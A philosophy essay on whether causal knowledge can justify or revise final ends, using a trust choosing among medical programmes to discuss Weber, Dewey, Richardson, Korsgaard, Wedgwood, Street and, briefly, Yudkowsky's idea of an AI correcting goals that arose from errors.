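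Hammersley (2017) reports that Weber's ideal of a value-neutral social science is now widely rejected, and argues that most of the objections rest on misconceptions. Weber accepted that scientists have values and that these determine what they choose to study. He also held that nobody can prove scientifically that science is worth doing. The neutrality applies to the results, which people with different values should be able to accept. For example, a trustee who doesn't care about pain should still agree that the clinic would relieve 90 years of it.

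### Finding out what an end involves

Weber thought that people could use science to prepare for choosing an end, but had to make the choice themselves. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people could go on learning about an end while they pursued it. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he describes ends as foreseen consequences that guide a present choice. In his example, people were already shooting before there were targets, and they set up targets after they liked some of the results. Achieving an end also has further consequences. Dewey compares people who pick out one consequence and ignore the rest to Joshua, who is supposed to have stopped the sun to suit himself.

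The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a walker who wants to reach a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a hungry-looking bear is waiting on the other side. By the time she works out how to cross, she no longer wants to go. Dewey would say she did not have a complete idea of her end until she knew what achieving it would take. He treats a value judgement as a prediction that if you do a certain thing, certain consequences will follow and you will value them. People test the prediction by acting on it.

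The usual objection is that this is still only reasoning about means. The walker turns back because she fears injury, and she had that fear before she saw the ditch. Dewey grants that deliberation always takes some likings for granted, but adds that people can examine each of them on another occasion. He also denies that the weight of each liking is fixed in advance. A man who normally buys cheap, hard-wearing suits may decide that style matters more in a suit for job interviews, and his earlier purchases don't show how much more.

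Suppose the trustees try screening for a year. They find that many of the tests pick up slow tumours that would never have killed anyone, and that treating these tumours leaves patients in pain for years. Weber could call this a harm that the trustees must weigh. Dewey would add that they can get better at weighing with experience, so if they change their goal, they may have discovered something about what is worth pursuing.

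However, they need some way of telling a discovery from a mere change of mind. For Dewey, a value judgement succeeds if it solves the problem people faced, as they describe it. A trustee who thinks the problem is early death and one who thinks it is untreated agony will judge the same year's results differently. Failure can make people redescribe their problem, just as a doctor may revise a diagnosis when a treatment fails. But each trustee may think the year's results confirmed their own description.

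The trustees can't rely on whether people come to like the results either, because people's preferences adapt to what they can get. Dewey's safeguard is to look at who would have the desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he holds that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. Causal knowledge supplies much of the foresight but not the sympathy, since a person could foresee everything a policy would do to its victims and not care. So for Dewey, causal knowledge helps people form ends as well as achieve them, but he still needs a standard of good character to tell which changes in ends are improvements.

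### Making a vague end exact

People can also revise an end by making it more definite. *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) distinguishes this from deducing an action from a rule and from finding a means. Our initial ends need not cover every possible act, so there is room to specify them. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, recommends choosing the specification that fits best with all of one's other ends, so that the choice isn't arbitrary.

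Suppose the trust's purpose is "the health of the town". The trustees can't agree on how many life-years a year of pain relief is worth, but they are sure that they shouldn't leave most of the relievable pain untreated. They therefore specify health as relieving at least half of the pain that any programme could relieve, and then adding as many life-years as possible. The most that any programme relieves is 90 years of pain, so the threshold is 45. Screening relieves only 20 and fails. General practice and the clinic both pass, and general practice adds 70 life-years to the clinic's 10, so the trustees can choose it without agreeing on an exchange rate.

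If they had been surer that nobody should die of something a test would catch, they might have required at least 80 life-years instead, and only screening would have passed. The causal model shows that this town cannot achieve both 80 life-years and 45 years of pain relief on this budget, but it doesn't show which requirement to relax.

In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, Garver describes three obstacles that Richardson tries to remove. The first is the idea that we deliberate *from* ends and so cannot deliberate about them. Yet someone who sets out to be a doctor may come to prefer law school after learning more about medicine. The second is the demand for a common measure of conflicting ends. Richardson answers that some of our firmest judgements are very concrete, so we need not derive everything from a few general principles. The third is the idea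 that justification must stop at an ultimate end. Richardson replies that the person deliberating ends the argument, and that no particular principle has to be the stopping point.

Garver finds these replies convincing but doubts that the obstacles are only philosophers' inventions. On his reading, Mill and Sidgwick insisted on a common measure to protect people from having to defend their ends in public. Others may fear that if reasoning can establish an end, later reasoning can overturn it. A charity with a settled purpose, for example, might prefer not to reopen the question every year.

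A more serious worry is that bad ends can fit together very well. A board of misers could specify health as whatever keeps the town's medical bills low, and this might suit everything else they wanted. Richardson could reply that real people's ends rarely fit together so well, so most misers would have some affection or loyalty that conflicted with the rest. That may be true of people, but the orthogonality thesis allows for a mind that wants only to count sand, and such a mind would have no other end that could conflict with its goal.

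### Choosing something to live for

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, points out that we cannot justify a final end by showing that it serves something further, as we do with the steps toward it. He argues that a person can still have a reason to choose one. He calls an end *maieutic*, from the Greek for midwifery, if it can be achieved only by acquiring other ends. Settling on a career is one example, because it involves taking on that career's aims. Having something to live for is a more general example. People achieve it by coming to care about something for its own sake, even if they first chose that thing because they needed something to live for.

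For example, a recently retired surgeon might join the trust's board and take up pain relief because her life feels empty. The plan will work only if she comes to care about the patients themselves. Causal knowledge could help her a good deal. If volunteers on the pain ward are still devoted to it after five years, while members of the screening committee usually lose interest, she has a reason to choose pain relief as a final end.

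But that reason comes from a goal she already has, so the study doesn't settle what her goals should be. The reason also concerns her life rather than pain, so model railways might have served equally well. The trust has no life to fill, so its trustees can't find its purpose this way.

Schmidtz's proposal assumes that having something to live for is worth wanting. Most people will accept this without argument, which makes the proposal stronger. But the proposal would give no reason to someone who didn't want something to live for.

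### Whether means-end reasoning can stand alone

Suppose the trustees want people to live longer, know that screening is the best way to achieve this, and spend the money on a brass band instead. They have made no mistake about what exists or what causes what, so it is hard to see how Hume could criticize them. Yet most people would say they were irrational even by the standard of their own goal.

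In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends an explanation she finds in Kant, arguing that the principle of taking the means to one's ends cannot stand alone. Unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to any. If longer lives are merely something the trustees happen to want, and they want a band more when the time comes, they seem to have changed their minds. To say that they failed, we have to suppose that they still had reason to pursue the goal. Herman (2007) traces this to Kant's view that free rational action depends on value, not just on valuing, which may be merely a favourable attitude.

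Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that nothing requires people to take the means to whatever they happen to desire, and notes that this encourages a moralising view of instrumental reason. Such a view struggles to explain why a burglar who forgets his crowbar seems to have made a mistake by *some* standard, even if he shouldn't be a burglar at all. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) discusses another answer, on which the considerations that favour an end also favour the means. On that answer, the trustees would have gone wrong by ignoring whatever made longer lives worth pursuing. If nothing did, their goal gave them no reason to choose screening over the band.

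In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay rejects the Kantian argument that anyone who accepts one rational norm that does not depend on desire has no principled ground for refusing others, such as moral ones. He doubts that even one such norm exists. For a norm of taking the means to one's goals to be satisfactory, people must be able to violate it, and it must be reasonable to expect them to comply with it. Finlay finds that no interpretation of the norm meets both conditions. In the brass band example, if having a goal means being fully set on it, the trustees who fund the band do not have the goal of longer lives, so they violate nothing. If having a goal means only wishing for it, they can violate the norm, but nobody can be expected to act on every wish.

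*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends a reading of Kant on which instrumental reason needs no further support. It treats how to achieve something as a theoretical question about facts. All parties can accept this description of what causal knowledge contributes. But on Korsgaard's view, knowing that screening is necessary for longer lives does not require the trustees to fund it unless their goal has some authority of its own.

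Even if she is right that there must be principles about ends, we still need to work out what they are. Kant held that everyone ought to have two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. Longer lives and less pain both contribute to the happiness of others, so the trustees would have to care about both and still choose a programme. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles from an account of agency, one close to a rule-based principle and the other close to a principle of producing good results. People would then have to weigh the two against each other.

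### What authority preferences have

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood raises a similar challenge to decision theory. He asks what authority our preferences have over what we should do, since if we can resist them, perhaps we sometimes should. In his main argument, which does not depend on this point, he tries to show that a utility function cannot measure preferences as followers of Hume must understand them.

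If preferring something means *liking* it more, a person's preferences can conflict without the person being irrational. A trustee may like screening for the lives it saves and dislike it for the fear it causes, and these feelings need not produce an overall ranking.

If preferring means *choosing*, the ranking can depend on what else is available. Wedgwood's example is a choice between careers in the army and the church, but the same could happen to the trust. Suppose that neither screening nor the clinic is better, so both are eligible. The trustees are then offered an improved screening programme that adds one more life-year. The original programme is no longer eligible, because the improved one beats it, but the clinic still is. The trustees would now choose the clinic over the original programme, although they had no preference between them before. A utility function that gives each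 option one score regardless of the alternatives can't represent this.

If preferring an option means *judging* it better, expected goodness has to guide the choice, because confidence that an option is better does not measure how much better it is. Wedgwood concludes that, in that case, preferences and utility are redundant.

A follower of Hume could answer that a preference is a distinct state of mind that belongs in none of these categories. Wedgwood objects to one such proposal because its defender never makes clear how this state differs from a value judgement. The objection is fair, but his own account has a similar gap. He accepts that a rational person may take 100 units of some good for certain over an even chance of 201 units or none, even though the gamble averages 100.5. The goodness that people ought to maximise must therefore be a special kind, "choiceworthiness", tailor-made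 for the theory of rational choice. Trustees who accept that they should maximise expected choiceworthiness still don't know how choiceworthy a year of pain relief is.

Causal knowledge plays nearly the same part here as in standard decision theory, where it helps to determine the probabilities and the available options. If Wedgwood is right, a high expected utility gives the trustees a reason to act only to the extent that their utilities measure how good the outcomes really are.

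### Goals that nobody can achieve

Instead of looking for a reason to adopt a goal, the trustees might use causal knowledge to eliminate some candidates. Dewey says that a wish becomes an aim only when somebody works out the means. Glow-worms and lightning suggested to many people that there could be light without lamps, but it remained a dream until an Edison studied how such light occurs and set out to reproduce it. Weber thinks that by studying the available means we can indirectly criticise an end as meaningless in existing conditions. The argument against an impossible goal would run as follows:

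1. If the trust ought to achieve a goal, then it can achieve it.
2. Nothing that the trust could do would achieve this goal.
3. So it is not true that the trust ought to achieve it.

A causal model can support the second premise if it covers all the trust's options and does not treat as fixed anything the trust could change. The first premise, that "ought" implies "can", is a claim about obligation, and no study of the programmes could establish it.

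The premise is also more plausible in some forms than in others. Wedgwood uses a weak form, on which "ought" implies at least metaphysical possibility, to argue that finite human beings cannot be required to have infinitely many preferences. This form is hard to deny, but it rules out very few goals, since even a town without pain is metaphysically possible. A form on which "can" means "can afford this year" would rule out many more, but it is less plausible, because someone who has gambled away borrowed money arguably still ought to repay it.

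Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the trust has no duty to *achieve* the goal. Suppose that the town's patients face a total of 200 years of severe pain and the trustees wish there were none. The clinic would leave 110 years of pain, general practice 140 and screening 180, so the trustees would rank the programmes in the same order as if their goal were "less pain". The impossible goal would be no help in choosing only if they counted anything short of complete success as failure, because all three programmes would then score zero. Aiming at the impossible may even be useful. Weber remarked in another lecture that people would not have achieved the possible if they had not repeatedly reached for the impossible.

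The conclusion that the trustees should stop *valuing* a town without pain needs a further premise, such as that people should not care about what they cannot change. The Stoics recommended something like this, and Aesop's fox did it without noticing when he could not reach the grapes. But a mother who wishes her dead child had lived is not making a mistake that a better causal model would correct.

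In any case, the trust can make progress towards both longer lives and less pain, so feasibility does not eliminate either.

### Goals with a suspicious history

Causal knowledge might also count against a goal by showing where the goal came from. Weber warned against drawing such conclusions too quickly. People's ultimate ends have changed through history, but he did not think this change settled whether they were valid, since mathematical knowledge is also a product of culture. He also noted that historians can explain how something arose without showing that it was worth having.

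Still, the cause of a belief is sometimes a reason to doubt it. If a trustee believes that screening adds 100 life-years only because a manufacturer's brochure says so, and the manufacturer would have printed that claim whether or not it was true, the trustee should become less confident. The philosopher Sharon Street made a related argument about values in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value, and ancestors who did not mind pain or death presumably left fewer descendants. Street asks how this influence is related to the truth about value, if that truth is independent of our attitudes.

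If selection's influence on our values had no relation to the truth about value, we could have arrived at that truth only by luck, like a sailor who hopes to reach Bermuda by drifting with the wind and tides. Alternatively, selection may have favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value. Street replies that biologists have a better explanation, which is that caring about survival helped our ancestors to survive whether or not survival was good.

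This argument would not help the trustees choose between longer lives and less pain, because natural selection explains both concerns equally well. It might make the trustees less sure of both. Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes, not that people should give up their goals. If she is right, a goal's origin in natural selection need not be a defect. Whether a goal's causal history undermines it can therefore depend on which theory of value is correct.

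The philosopher David Enoch defends independent values by assuming that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, natural selection pushed people towards a true belief by making them value survival, though not because the belief was true. Critics object that this assumes some of what is in dispute. But anyone who says that selection made people value the wrong things also needs some idea of what they should have valued instead.

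In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should examine the causes of its own goals. The AI would model the process that led to its creation, including what its programmers did and why, and judge which parts of that process were errors. For example, if a programmer had mistyped an instruction, the AI could discover that nobody had intended the resulting goal and correct that goal.

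The trust could face a similar case if its copy of the deed read "lengthen the days of the sick" and a letter then turned up proving that the founder had dictated "lighten". The trustees would have good reason to change their goal from longer lives to less pain because they had learned that a clerk made a copying error. That reason depends on the premise that they should follow the founder's intention rather than the clerk's error, which most people would accept without stating it. But some lawyers think that courts should follow the words of a statute even where the legislators meant something else, and trustees who took the same view of deeds could read the letter and still pursue longer lives.

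Suppose the letter adds that the founder cared about pain because he had watched his mother die in agony. One trustee thinks grief distorted his judgement, while another thinks he learned at her bedside how bad pain is. They agree on every causal step from his mother's death to the deed. To decide whether the process contained an error, they also need a standard for how people ought to come by their goals.

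Yudkowsky's AI would apply the standards it already had, with help from its programmers. People also have to start from their own standards, and they can correct a good deal this way. But an AI that considered every instruction valid as typed would find nothing wrong with a typing error, even if it accurately understood what caused the error.

### Whether every view needs a premise

Arguments from a goal's feasibility or origin need a normative premise to count against the goal. Their defenders can reply that every view needs such a premise. Weber gives teachers firm advice but admits that nobody can demonstrate scientifically what a teacher's duty is. Hume observes that people lose a desire when they discover that it rests on a mistake, but anyone who says they *ought* to lose it relies on a norm. Even a researcher who concludes from a trial that screening works needs a standard for how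 much evidence is enough, and the trial does not provide it.

This seems a good reply to anyone who would reject an argument about ends merely because it has a normative premise. It would be absurd to ignore the letter about the clerk because the founder's authority doesn't follow from facts about handwriting. But some of these premises are much more secure than others. The two trustees who disagree about the founder's grief probably agree on what makes a good trial, so further evidence could lead them to agree about the effects of screening. They could also agree that a slip of the pen shouldn't decide how the trust spends its money. However, they can't agree about what the founder learned at his mother's bedside unless one of them concedes part of the dispute about pain.
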